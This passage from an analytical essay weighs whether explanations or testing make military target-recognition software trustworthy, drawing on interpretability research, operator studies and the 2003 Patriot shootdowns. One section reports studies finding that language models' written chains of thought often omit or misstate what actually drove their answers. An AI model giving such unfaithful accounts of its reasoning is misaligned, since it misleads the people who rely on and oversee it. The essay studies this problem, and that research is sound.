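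A heat map can reveal that a model relies on a shortcut even when it scores 98 per cent, and an experiment can then confirm this. That supports using heat maps during development, when engineers have time to follow up a suspicion. It gives much weaker support for relying on a single map shown beside a single target. Somebody also has to look at the maps, and *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a paper on recognising military vehicles, points out that this manual step limits their use for systematic checks.

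### A language model's account of its own answer

Suppose the army adds a language model to the ranking program, and the model writes out, step by step, why the lorry comes first. Researchers call this text a chain of thought. It reads like the reasons the officer wants, but the model generates it word by word, like any other text, and nothing in that process guarantees that the written steps are the ones that led to the answer.

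*Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) summarises four ways in which Lanham and colleagues tested this:

- They asked for the answer without any reasoning and compared it with the answer given after reasoning.
- They inserted a mistake into the steps and checked whether the answer changed.
- They rephrased the steps while keeping their meaning.
- They replaced the steps with meaningless filler.

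If a model's answer stays the same after someone corrupts its reasoning steps, those steps probably did not produce the answer. Lanham and colleagues found that faithfulness varied widely across tasks, and that larger and more capable models gave less faithful reasoning on most of the tasks studied. In earlier work covered by the same review, Turpin and colleagues found that the reasoning sometimes justified an answer that something else had already determined.

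In another test, the experimenter records the model's answer to a multiple-choice question, then asks again with an added hint, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is" followed by a different option. The experimenter examines only the cases where the model switches to the professor's option. If the written steps never mention the professor, many researchers count them as unfaithful. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) disputes this, arguing that steps can be faithful without mentioning the hint and that searching the text for the hint can mislead. Its experiments use three fairly small models.

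The dispute over how to define faithfulness matters less to the officer than to the researchers. Suppose someone adds the line "The brigade commander believes this is a launcher", the lorry moves to the top of the list, and the explanation mentions only the cylinders. The cylinders may have contributed to the ranking, but under any of the definitions the explanation omits a cause that the officer would want to know about.

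Measuring what happens inside the model may help. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, translate each layer's internal state into words as the model writes, and train a classifier to recognise patterns associated with unfaithful steps. They report that the method carries over to other datasets and model designs. An army that used it would be relying on a second learned system to check the first, and would need to know how often the second was wrong.

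Mondal and colleagues found a similar gap between a model's statements and its internal numbers. They asked the language model Gemma 4 to state its confidence in 35,200 answers about satellite images. Of the stated figures, 98.7 per cent were 0.9 or higher, so they hardly distinguished strong evidence from weak. In most comparisons, the model's internal probabilities for "yes" and "no" gave better results. The ranking program's log should therefore include those probabilities as well as the text.

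### Rudin's alternative

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, rejects explaining opaque models afterwards. She thinks doing so is likely to perpetuate bad practice and could cause catastrophic harm, and that people should design interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) goes further and questions whether such decisions ever require an opaque model, adding that most people who use machine learning never try to build an interpretable one.

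A simple enough model, such as the rule about nine-metre vehicles with cylinders, needs no separate explanation that might be unfaithful. The argument for using such models is most convincing for tables whose columns already mean something, such as the age, mileage and climate of each lorry in the brake-pad forecast. A short formula may predict demand about as well as a network does, though it may take more computing to find. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) reports that one method for finding very compact decision trees takes up to a hundred times as long as ordinary tree-building.

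Images and language are harder, because a single pixel means nothing by itself and nobody has written down which combinations of pixels make up a launch tube. Neural networks do well because they learn useful features from the data. *A Gap Between Decision Trees and Neural Networks* (2026) gives a mathematical reason to expect some loss of accuracy from simpler models. It identifies problems with many inputs in which high accuracy requires a complex boundary between the classes.

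Designers of interpretable image models therefore usually keep a learned network for the features and simplify the steps after it. In a concept bottleneck model, the network scores an image for named concepts, such as "tubes" or "more than four axles", and a simple formula turns those scores into a label. The officer can see that the lorry scored high on "tubes" and correct that score if the objects are actually logs. A prototype model compares the image with stored examples and reports which ones the image resembles.

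Concept models can also give false reasons. The score for "tubes" may also carry information about wheel ruts, a fault researchers call leakage. In *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images*, Bénard, Arfib and colleagues (2026), several of whom work for the defence company Thales, tested for leakage by planting irrelevant concepts that had absorbed information from the relevant ones. On overhead images of vehicles, aircraft and boats, with about five concepts for each class, 59 per cent of the concepts selected by the standard method were planted. Their own method selected none of the planted concepts. An army that buys a concept model should ask for a test like this, because a readable list of concepts looks equally convincing with or without leakage.

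### Measured gaps in accuracy

*Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) says that forcing every prediction through named concepts often lowers accuracy. Designers can recover some of the lost accuracy by adding unnamed channels that bypass the concepts, but part of each prediction then has no readable reason. Other recent results vary widely. *OPAL* (2026) compares prototype models with ordinary networks on photographs of birds, cars, pets, dogs and flowers. *ProtoSemImage* (2026) sorts documents into 20 topics, and *Aperture* compares averaged concept scores from a language model with that model's direct answer.

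| Test | Interpretable model | Opaque comparison | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five sets of photographs (*OPAL*) | As good or better in 39 of 45 trials | The same networks without prototypes | +2.9 on average, −1.0 at worst |
| Documents on 20 topics (*ProtoSemImage*) | 17.8% | 57.2% | −39.4 |
| Industrial sites, using Gemma 4 (Mondal and colleagues) | 80.2 | 70.4 | +9.8 |
| Industrial sites, using Gemini 3.1 (Mondal and colleagues) | 95.7 | 90.1 | +5.6 |

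The figures for industrial sites are F1 scores, which combine missed sites and false alarms into one number out of 100.

A diagnostic test in *ProtoSemImage* separates the accuracy loss on documents into two parts. The model first compresses each text into four channels, much like the colour channels of a picture. An ordinary classifier applied to the compressed text reaches 44.5 per cent accuracy. The compression therefore accounts for about 13 points of the loss, and comparing the result with prototypes accounts for about 27 more. A different interpretable design might lose much less, so the loss is weaker evidence for a general trade-off than it first appears.

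*Prototype-based Explainable Neural Networks with Channel-specific Reasoning for Geospatial Learning Tasks* (2026) shows how much an explainable model's accuracy can depend on its design. On an artificial task with handwritten digits, a standard prototype model reached 68.5 per cent accuracy and an ordinary network reached 93.7 per cent. A prototype model that treated each data channel separately reached 97.8 per cent, because the labels in that task depended on individual channels.

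Some researchers now deny that there is a trade-off between interpretability and accuracy. Barbiero (2026), in *The Standard Interpretable Model*, calls it "an artefact of model design" and reports interpretable language models that perform as well as opaque ones. Stammer, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *AnyBottle*, pick a small set of concepts from a sparse autoencoder and come close to an opaque model's accuracy on six image and two text datasets. They still want a person to check the concepts' names, because the model may use a well-named concept for the wrong reason. Both sets of results come from the designers themselves, and independent teams would need to repeat them on data like the army's.

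There is better evidence that a model can be accurate without being opaque. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) collected more than 15,000 responses from people who judged where features inside six image networks occurred and what they represented. People's understanding of a network's features did not correlate with the network's performance. But the large general-purpose networks, which developers pretrain on broad data and then adapt to many tasks, were consistently harder to understand than networks of the same size that learned from labelled images. An army that adopts the newest models may therefore lose interpretability for no technical reason.

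The gains Mondal and colleagues report are averages, and in places the concept route did worse than the direct answer, by 3.3 points on American sites with Gemini 3.1 and by 5.3 on Russian sites with Qwen 3.5. The concept scores also come from an opaque language model, so an analyst can see that a site was labelled a coal plant partly because of a chimney, but not why the model reported a chimney. In the launcher example, the analyst would likewise not know why the model reported tubes.

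### What the military data can show so far

Bénard and colleagues trained a concept model to imitate an opaque detector that finds vehicles, aircraft and boats in overhead images. The concept model agreed with the detector's label 93 per cent of the time with about ten concepts for each class, and 88 per cent of the time with three. It also reproduced 80 per cent of the variation in the detector's vehicle score. If the army used the concept model only to explain the detector, about 7 in 100 explanations would give reasons for a label the detector had not chosen. If the army used the concept model's labels instead of the detector's, the explanations would apply to the model that chose the labels, but the army would have to find out which model was more often correct.

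In one example, the model classified a car only a few pixels wide as a "vehicle". The concepts that contributed most were the road around it and a white blurry shape on a darker background. A tank commander who read this explanation would know to be careful when the model labels something pale beside a road as a vehicle.

*An Interpretable Two-Stage Feature Decomposition Method for Deep Learning-based SAR ATR* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) expresses a radar network's features as combinations of simple shapes, such as cylinders and corners, whose radar echoes physicists understand. It reports 99.96 per cent accuracy on MSTAR, slightly above the 99.1 per cent of Shaya's opaque network, but the two teams trained their models differently, so the comparison is rough. MSTAR is also a poor test of whether interpretability reduces accuracy, because a network can score 73 per cent on it without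 any vehicle in the picture. On a harder set of six types of ship, the interpretable method averaged 85.1 per cent and recognised none of the general cargo ships.

Shaya's results suggest that the loss of accuracy may depend on where the army tests. He also used ATRNet-STAR, a newer collection with 40 types of civilian vehicle, and compared networks trained on full images with networks trained on the vehicle alone. When the training and test images came from the same scenes, removing the background lowered accuracy from 90.8 to 87.3 per cent. When he trained on two simple scenes and tested on three cluttered ones, removing the background raised accuracy from 22.8 to 30.8 per cent, which is still far too low for targeting. Removing the background doesn't make a network interpretable, but it does force the network to use evidence that an officer would accept as a reason.

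Small differences in accuracy can matter a lot when launchers are rare. If an interpretable version of the launcher classifier wrongly flagged one more in every hundred ordinary vehicles, it would add about ten false flags per thousand vehicles to the usual 20. The worst result in *OPAL* was a loss of one percentage point.

### What would settle the question

Engineers could test whether explanations are faithful by building networks that rely on a known feature. For example, they could add wheel ruts to every launcher in the training photographs and to nothing else, then move the ruts to other vehicles and confirm that the launcher score follows them. A separate team, unaware that the ruts were planted, would use each explanation method to identify what drives the score. The team would also examine networks with no planted shortcut to see how often it reported one anyway. An army could then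 compare methods by how often they miss a real shortcut and how often they report a false one. If a method identified the ruts in nine cases out of ten and rarely raised a false alarm, a duty to explain targeting software would be realistic. If it did little better than guessing, a legal duty to give reasons for each output would produce plausible but unreliable explanations.

To measure the loss of accuracy, a team would train an opaque model and an interpretable one on the same military images, tune them with equal effort, and test them in a district and season absent from the training images. It should set both to find nine in ten launchers, then count each model's false flags. It should also repeat Shaya's tests on the vehicle alone and the background alone, to check whether either model is relying on the background. If the interpretable model raised no more false flags than the opaque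 one, the army could follow Rudin's recommendation for that task with almost no loss of accuracy. If it raised many more, the army would have to show that officers who see the interpretable model's reasons catch enough of the extra mistakes.

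## Do explanations improve operators' decisions?

Even a truthful explanation protects civilians only if it helps the officer who reads it refuse more of the wrong strikes. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) cites a review which found that a large part of the research instead uses questionnaires and interviews to measure how satisfied users are with an explanation.

An explanation can raise an officer's trust in the launcher classifier, so that the officer approves more of its flags. It can improve the officer's understanding, so that the officer expects the classifier to confuse launchers with timber lorries. It can also improve the officer's decisions, so that the officer approves flags on launchers and rejects flags on lorries. Only better decisions reduce civilian harm, and more trust can increase it if the officer approves more mistaken flags.

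Of the classifier's 29 flags per thousand vehicles, nine are right and 20 are wrong. Suppose explanations make officers 10 percentage points more likely to approve any flag. On average they will then hit 0.9 more launchers and order two more wrong strikes. In a laboratory test where the software is right in 80 cases out of 100, the same rise in trust would add eight correct decisions and two mistakes, and the researchers would report an improvement. If a is the rise in acceptance,

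change in correct decisions = a × (right outputs − wrong outputs)

A study therefore has to report its results separately for correct and incorrect advice. Otherwise, readers can't tell whether the results would apply in a district where most flags are wrong.

Understanding a system doesn't guarantee good decisions. In *Explainable AI (XAI)*, Turek describes a medical study in which radiologists saw examples that explained how software detected a collapsed lung. They could predict the software's verdict better than they could predict whether the lung had collapsed. *Don't Explain without Verifying Veracity* (2020) reviews research on whether people who understand a system also perform better with it. It finds a correlation overall but contradictory results in individual studies.

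### DARPA's user studies

DARPA's Explainable AI programme, which ran from 2017 to 2021, treated understanding, trust and performance as separate measures. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), one of the programme's reports, gives the example of an explainable drone that is slower than an ordinary one, because it has to interact with its user, but more likely to succeed.

About 12,700 people took part in the programme's experiments. Researchers guided 1,900 of them, and the rest worked alone, for instance on paid online platforms. Turek, a DARPA manager, reports that users preferred systems that explained their decisions. Explanations improved performance only when the task was hard enough for people to need them, and they helped more when the AI was wrong, especially in unusual cases. The effort of interpreting them could also worsen performance. Turek lists these as general lessons,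 without effect sizes, so they don't show how many errors an army could expect explanations to prevent.

*Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (Druce, Niehaus and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment in which one of the programme's teams measured people's decisions directly. The team recruited people with 50 to 100 hours' experience of the strategy game StarCraft II. Each player defended a base with two groups of five marines and could hand one group to an AI helper that was good in some situations and bad in others. Players earned points for surviving marines and the condition of the base. They played alone, then with the helper, then with the helper again after studying explanations of its past choices.

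After studying the explanations, players understood the helper better and scored higher with it. The team found no evidence of a significant improvement without explanations, so practice alone is a less likely cause. The result is relevant to the officer because the players, though not soldiers, also had to decide when to rely on the software. The players studied the explanations between games because the team considered real-time explanations of such a complex AI impossible.

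The team's first StarCraft scenario was too complicated to explain to a non-expert in about an hour. In an earlier project with the arcade game Amidar, the AI played well, but the team could not get sensible explanations of its moves. The AI had memorised good moves for familiar situations, and its score fell sharply after small changes to the board. Being hard to explain was a sign that the AI was unreliable, which is a reason for engineers to attempt explanations even if operators never see them.

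### Cadets, civilians and wrong advice

An officer may approve a strike because the screen shows a confidence score of 0.91, even though the footage shows logs. This is automation bias, which means accepting a machine's advice against other evidence. Algorithm aversion is the opposite fault of rejecting a machine's advice despite good reason to accept it.

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. The cadets had seven or ten seconds to judge from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers decided at random whether the advice was right. They compared the cadets with 702 civilians of similar age and education who had done the same task in an earlier survey.

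| Measure | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice rounds | 77% | 52% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of easier rounds with wrong AI advice (adjusted) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| 95% confidence interval for that share | 4.4–12.1% | 15.0–21.3% |
| Did not follow right AI advice, as a share of the easier AI rounds analysed | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the civilians, even after adjustment for practice scores, sex, age and attitudes to AI. Kahn and colleagues think military training may be the reason but say they cannot prove it. The cadets also took the test three years later than the civilians, in 2025, when AI tools were more familiar.

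The similar figures for right advice are harder to interpret. Kahn and colleagues write that they analysed rounds in which the AI contradicted the person's first answer. But their analysis covers 1,592 rounds, which is about the total number of easier rounds with AI advice (702 civilians played five each and received advice in about 45 per cent of them, or about 1,580). The analysis therefore seems to include people whose first answer was already right and who had no reason to change it. If so, the figures for right advice do not measure distrust.

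Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when they read that the adviser had undergone "extensive testing and training" as when they read that testing was still under way. Civilians of the same age changed theirs almost as often under one description as the other. The cadets' response was sensible, but it could not improve their answers because the advice was equally likely to be wrong under either description. An army that overstated how well it had tested its classifier could mislead careful officers in the same way.

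*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports a survey experiment with 9,000 civilian adults in nine countries, designed to find out who relies on AI most. People with the least familiarity with AI had a 19 per cent probability of switching their answer after AI advice. The probability rose to 29 per cent at moderate familiarity and fell to 22 per cent at the highest level. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. However, the figures include switches to both right and wrong answers, so they measure reliance, not error. They are still a reason to test officers after a short course on AI, in case it has made them trust AI more without making them more careful.

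Neither experiment gave people explanations. The recent evidence on explanations comes from civilian tasks. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalyses two experiments, in which people spotted deceptive texts or judged whether a text was positive or negative. It measures the value of an explanation as the difference in accuracy between people with and without it. All three kinds of explanation reliably improved decisions about deceptive texts, but their value differed substantially between the two tasks. The paper also estimates that people who used the information effectively could be roughly 10 to 15 per cent more accurate than with the AI's prediction alone, though actual gains may be smaller.

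In *Engaging with AI* (2025), a study of high-stakes decisions, written explanations slightly raised users' opinion of the AI's accuracy, but the change could easily have been due to chance (p = 0.272). That opinion is also a measure of trust, not of whether users made better decisions. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) tested understanding by asking people to predict an image classifier's decisions after a training phase. People who had seen uninformative explanations did worse than people who had seen none, so the doubts about whether explanations are true matter in practice.

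### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The Patriot air-defence system has an automatic mode in which it fires unless the crew stops it. On 23 March 2003, a battery protecting an airfield in northern Kuwait shot down a British Tornado and killed both crew members, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing*. The Patriot had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile. Two days later, SpaceNews reported, another battery locked on to an American F-16. The battery did not fire, but the F-16's crew took it for an enemy battery and fired on it.

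Commanders responded by putting the launchers on standby, so that someone would check again before the system fired. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes how this failed. Radar interference produced a false missile track, and a battalion-level officer ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, intending only that they prepare. But the batteries were still in automatic mode, and the first available launcher fired. Because there was no missile, the interceptor hit a US Navy F-18 instead, killing its pilot.

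The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, reviewed the cases and found that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. The system was designed for heavy missile attacks, but in Iraq it faced nine enemy missiles and some 41,000 friendly flights. Even with a very low error rate, it was likely to hit a friendly aircraft eventually. The launcher classifier has the same problem when launchers are scarce.

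Automation bias was only one cause of the Patriot shootdowns. The board also blamed poor communication between units and faults in the equipment used to identify friendly aircraft. The Patriot's fire-control logic came from an anti-missile system of the early 1970s, so the shootdowns were not caused by a learned system that nobody could explain. An explanation on the screen might have prompted a crew to question a track, but only if the crew had the time and training to do so.

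Hawley, a psychologist who worked on the Patriot for more than 35 years, thinks it is unrealistic to expect people to watch a usually reliable machine for hours and catch its rare mistakes. He quotes an American general who described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Better software can make the problem worse. Kahn and colleagues cite a review in which people made more errors of this kind with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. If an improved launcher classifier raised half as many false alarms but officers missed twice the share of them, there would be just as many wrong strikes.

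The *Vincennes* disaster shows that operators can also trust a system too little. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's combat system correctly identified the airliner as civilian and that the crew rejected this under extreme stress, although Wood blames the crew's overconfidence in the system. An explanation that only made crews more suspicious of their software could cause another such disaster.

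### Minutes and seconds

After the second shootdown, the Air Force required Patriot units to get its permission for each engagement. Hawley points out that an approaching ballistic missile often leaves too little time for this. A crew with seconds to act can't read even a good explanation, check another sensor and consult a colleague. In such cases, explanations can be used only before the engagement, as in the StarCraft study, or afterwards, when investigators want to know what went wrong.

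In planned targeting, the time an officer can spend checking each target usually depends on how many targets the army wants to approve. Suppose an officer needs three minutes to study the footage and half a minute to read an explanation. Checking 29 flagged targets takes about an hour and 40 minutes. Checking 200 takes 11 hours and 40 minutes, which is longer than an eight-hour shift. The army can then assign a second officer, shorten the list or accept weaker checks.

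Software also saves time that an army can use for checking. Kahn and colleagues cite reports that during the war against Iran, the Maven Smart System, an American targeting aid, gave senior commanders information within minutes that used to take hours or days. A commander can use the hours saved to check each target more thoroughly or to attack more targets. The lorry beside the houses is an intermediate case, since it may leave before the officer finishes a three-minute check.

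Reviewing an explanation also takes time. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) describes a study of 100 people in which longer explanations slowed users down and left them less satisfied. An officer with three minutes may do better to skip the explanation and spend all of them on the footage.

### Error rates, warnings and rehearsed failures

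Armies can also help officers without explaining individual outputs, for example by showing calibrated confidence. If a system is calibrated, about 90 of every 100 flags marked "90 per cent" are correct. Instead of 0.91, the officer's screen would show about 31 per cent for a flag in the district, or 82 per cent when the sawmill is closed. The cadets' response to the description of testing suggests that officers would use such a figure, but this evidence is indirect because the cadets saw a sentence about testing rather than a measured error rate.

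Software can also warn that an input is unfamiliar. Engineers record how the classifier represents its training images internally, measure how far a new image's representation is from those, and set a distance beyond which the screen shows a warning. In the Amidar project, a change that made the game no harder for a person ruined the AI's performance, which shows why such a warning could be useful. The project doesn't show that operators would act on one. An officer who sees a warning on every fifth image may soon ignore them all, so the army would have to test how often the warnings are justified. The software would also give no warning about an enemy decoy that looks just like the launchers in the training photographs.

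Training on known failures has more direct support from military experience. Hawley recommends giving crews hard cases that teach them when to trust the system and when to check it more closely. The Army added incidents like those of 2003 to Patriot training and taught operators to question the system's classifications, but it did not substantially lengthen the training. Hawley reports that similar errors still occurred in tests when events departed from the script, so rehearsing known failures may not prepare crews for new ones.

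The order in which trainees see a system's successes and failures may also matter. *Don't Explain without Verifying Veracity* cites a study in which whether users first saw correct or mistaken outputs affected their understanding and performance more than explanations did. Engineers can also make failures easier to learn. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* describes a study in which 25 people formed a more accurate picture of an AI when its errors followed a pattern. A classifier that consistently mistakes timber lorries for launchers may therefore be safer for a trained officer to use than a slightly more accurate one whose errors seem random.

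### What each view can claim

People who think the law requires understandable systems can cite the studies of StarCraft players and deceptive texts as evidence that explanations sometimes improve decisions. The Patriot cases support their demand that operators understand a system's weaknesses. None of these results shows that an officer needs an explanation for every output.

People who rely on tested performance can use the evidence that explanations take time and attention, and that cadets paid attention to reported testing. But they can't assume that an experienced officer will catch the software's mistakes. The army has to test the officer and the classifier together, because their combined error rate is the one that matters to the people in the houses.

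The results fit graded requirements best, because the value of an explanation varies with the task, but they also complicate grading by risk. A rule that demanded the most detailed on-screen reasons for the riskiest systems would require them for the loitering munition, even though, as Wood points out, nobody is there to read them. The ranked list poses less risk but gives operators more opportunity to use explanations.

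### A trial with real officers

An army could answer much of this question with a trial on a training area. It would park launchers, timber lorries and decoys among ordinary vehicles, fly drones over them and ask officers to approve or refuse the classifier's flags. The organisers would know what every vehicle was, and nobody would fire.

The army would randomly assign officers to three groups. All would see the footage and the measured error rate for the conditions. The second group would also see explanations that had passed faithfulness tests, and the third would see a sham heat map that only traced the vehicle's edges. The sham is necessary because any extra picture may make people look longer. Each officer would work under both a twenty-second and a three-minute limit, over several weeks, because Turek warns that results can change with time. The organisers would count approvals of false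 flags separately from refusals of real launchers.

The number of false flags each group must judge depends on the improvement the army hopes to detect. If officers approve a share p₁ of false flags without explanations and p₂ with them, then for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level,

n ≈ 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

In the earlier comparison, explanations had to cut the officers' misses from 10 to 4 per cent to make up for a less accurate classifier. A study would need about 280 false flags in each group to detect that reduction, and about 3,200 to detect a fall from 10 to 8 per cent. Both numbers would be higher in practice because decisions by the same officer tend to be similar.

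If the officers with faithful explanations approved fewer false flags than both other groups, without refusing more real launchers, the army would have good grounds to require explanations for the ranked list. If they improved only when they had three minutes, the army should also require that officers get that much time. If they did no better than the officers with the sham map, the army should focus on measuring error rates and making training harder.

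## Can testing replace explanation?

Wood's argument for opaque systems relies on the assumption that commanders can learn from testing when a system works and when it fails. Whether this is true depends on how much a limited number of trials can establish and how long the results stay true once the system is in the field.

### How many trials a claim needs

Suppose the army wants to claim that its classifier wrongly flags fewer than one ordinary vehicle in 1,000. Testers drive ordinary vehicles under the drone and count the false flags. If the true error rate is p and each trial is independent of the others, the chance of getting through n trials without an error is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 95 per cent confidence, the test must be long enough that a classifier with an error rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 would get through it cleanly at most 5 per cent of the time:

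0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,994.2

The testers therefore need 2,995 trials with no false flags. If they see one, they need about 4,740 trials in total to make the same claim.

Good classifiers often fail this test. One that errs once in 2,000 vehicles, half the claimed rate, has a 22 per cent chance of completing 2,995 trials without an error. Repeating the test until the classifier passes, as an army in a hurry may be tempted to do, invalidates the guarantee. If the army ran the test ten times and reported only the best run, a classifier with an error rate of 1 in 1,000 would pass about 40 per cent of the time.

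Independent trials are also hard to get, because successive frames of a drone video are nearly identical. For this reason, Eker, Fokkinga and colleagues (2026), in *RGB-to-IR image translation for infrared vehicle detection in unseen UAV domains*, kept only every tenth frame of one video collection. If 2,995 frames show only 30 different vehicles, the test is closer to 30 independent trials, and 30 trials without an error cannot rule out an error rate of 9 per cent.

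The same limit applies to conditions. If only 30 of the 2,995 vehicles passed at dusk, the army has only 30 trials of evidence about dusk. It would need 14,975 error-free trials to make the original claim separately for clear daylight, dusk, rain, snow and smoke. Even then, the claim would cover only the kinds of vehicle and ground in the tests.

### What 95 per cent accuracy means on a road

Commanders may see a single accuracy figure instead of these details. Suppose 10,000 vehicles use a road in a month and 100 of them are military. A classifier correctly identifies 95 per cent of the military vehicles and 95 per cent of the civilian ones. It therefore flags as military 95 of the military vehicles and 495 of the 9,900 civilian ones. About 16 per cent of its 590 flags are correct.

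In general, if π is the share of vehicles that are military, s the share of military vehicles that the classifier flags, and f the share of civilian vehicles that it flags,

share of flags that are correct = sπ / [sπ + f(1 − π)]

The same classifier gives very different results on different roads:

| Military share of traffic | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|
| 50% | 95% |
| 10% | 68% |
| 1% | 16% |
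| 0.1% | 2% |

Testers often use similar numbers of military and civilian pictures because this measures both kinds of error efficiently. On the road in the example, fewer than one in six flags will be right, but a commander who reads "95 per cent accurate" in the testers' report may expect 19 in 20 to be. A useless program that never flagged anything would be 99 per cent accurate on that road.

For nine in ten flags to be correct, the classifier could flag only ten or eleven of the 9,900 civilian vehicles. When targets are this rare, a commander therefore needs a false-alarm rate of roughly 1 in 1,000, which takes 2,995 trials without an error to demonstrate.

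Published figures on military systems seldom allow this calculation. Ukraine was the first conventional war to test Project Maven, the American programme behind the Maven Smart System. The Kyiv Independent, citing Bloomberg, reported that the technology was improving but still had a long way to go. Older press accounts said Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, against 84 per cent for analysts working with the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps. Those figures do not separate missed objects from false alarms, so they cannot show how many of Maven's alerts were right. The Pentagon appears not to have published a later comparison.

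### New places, heights and sensors

Even a correct test result can stop applying if conditions change, if an enemy interferes, or if engineers alter the system.

Eker and colleagues, at the Dutch research organisation TNO, measured how new surroundings affect software that finds vehicles in infrared drone footage. They trained it on three collections of images and tested it on two others. They used mean average precision (mAP), a score from 0 to 100 that combines finding each vehicle with marking its position accurately. The software scored 50.8 on a collection whose views resembled the training images, but 25.6 on one filmed from 5 to 20 metres up, a much lower height than in most of the training footage. Some of the gap may be because the second collection is harder for any detector.

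They then converted ordinary colour photographs from the new settings into artificial infrared images and added these to the training set, which raised the scores to 60.1 and 38.4. Detectors trained on real infrared images from the new settings still did better. An army can therefore prepare for a new district before it has infrared footage, but it should expect some loss of performance.

In Shaya's radar experiments, described earlier, networks identified 90.8 per cent of vehicles correctly in familiar scenes but only 22.8 per cent in unfamiliar, cluttered ones.

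Buyers may also choose the wrong product if they test only in conditions similar to those in the training data. *SULAND v2* (2026) compares detectors that look for landmines in pictures from drones and ground robots. The detectors' ranking changed when the location, terrain and lighting differed from the training images, and larger models were not consistently more robust than smaller ones.

The software may show no sign that anything is wrong. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reports an older American test in which a targeting algorithm was right about 25 per cent of the time, but its confidence in its answers was 90 per cent. According to the general quoted in flyingpenguin's *Subtle Tweak to AI Blows Up Missile Accuracy Test*, the algorithm first received images of a single missile from an oblique angle, and the testers then switched to a different sensor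 that looked for several missiles from almost directly above.

Simulation lets testers vary some conditions, such as weather, without waiting for them to occur. In *Multiple Distribution Shift*, Ngu, Taparia and colleagues (2025) built six sets of simulated aerial images, each with different weather. They trained a detector on each set and tested the detectors on mixtures of weather. But a simulation includes only the changes someone thought to add, so it may leave out whatever confuses the software in real snow.

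### Camouflage and decoys

A second TNO team, Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026), measured how camouflage affects the detection of military vehicles. In *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, they trained a detector on 360 photographs of 15 types of vehicle without camouflage. Its mean average precision (mAP) was 86.6 on new pictures of uncamouflaged vehicles and 56.8 on camouflaged ones. Most of the photographs were close-ups in which a person could still see the vehicle clearly. The detector's main difficulty was telling similar types apart, such as one tank from another.

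The team then used an image-editing model, Qwen Image Edit, to add artificial camouflage to the training photographs. This raised the score on camouflaged vehicles to 69.9 without harming performance on uncamouflaged ones. Simply drawing black bars across the photographs raised that score to 62.6, so part of the benefit came from training on partly hidden vehicles. The results varied by type of camouflage. Multi-spectral camouflage, in the last column below, changes a vehicle's surface but leaves most of its outline visible.

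| Training photographs | No camouflage | Foliage | Netting | Multi-spectral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real only | 86.6 | 54.1 | 60.4 | 75.4 |
| One quarter edited | 87.7 | 74.2 | 74.8 | 70.9 |
| One quarter edited, by a model tuned on real camouflage | 86.1 | 68.9 | 74.3 | 76.5 |
| One half edited, by the tuned model | 85.6 | 62.9 | 72.3 | 79.8 |

These figures are averages of three training runs with a single kind of detector. The camouflaged test set had only 303 pictures, and the team could find pictures of only four vehicle types with multi-spectral camouflage. The drop of about 30 points is too large to be due to chance, but an army's own detector could lose more or less than that.

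Deception also invalidates the statistics behind the 2,995 trials, which measure how often the classifier errs on vehicles that turn up by chance. Suppose a certain pattern of tape on a roof makes the classifier see a launcher, and one vehicle in a million carries that pattern by accident. The testers will almost certainly never see it, but an enemy who discovers it can tape it to every bus in the district, or use a different pattern to hide every launcher. The error rate on affected vehicles could then rise from almost nothing to nearly 100 per cent overnight.

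The army therefore needs testers who try to defeat the classifier. A successful attack reveals a weakness, but if they fail for a month, the army knows only that the classifier resisted those testers for that month. No formula converts their failure into an error rate against a cleverer enemy.

### Updates and weapons that keep learning

Developers can respond to a new decoy by retraining the classifier on pictures of it, but retraining can happen faster than review, as Wood and Rebera noted. Wood and Hamilton (2026) add in *Winning by the Rules* that small changes to the training data can alter a model's behaviour in ways that are hard to understand.

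The camouflage figures show how this could happen. Suppose an army fielded the detector in the third row of the table, then replaced it with the one in the fourth because the enemy had started using multi-spectral covers. The score would rise by 3.3 points on those covers but fall by six on foliage. If the army tested the update only on the covers, it would miss the drop on foliage. The researchers were comparing separately trained detectors, not updating a fielded weapon, and with three runs for each, some of the difference may be chance.

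A new version of a model can be more accurate overall and still make mistakes its users don't expect. If it corrects 30 of the old version's mistakes but makes 10 new ones, officers who had learned where the old version failed won't know about the new mistakes. Testers should therefore run both versions on the same images and list every case where the answers differ. They should also include images the engineers have never seen, because engineers who keep adjusting a model until it passes a familiar test will eventually produce one that performs better on the test than on the battlefield.

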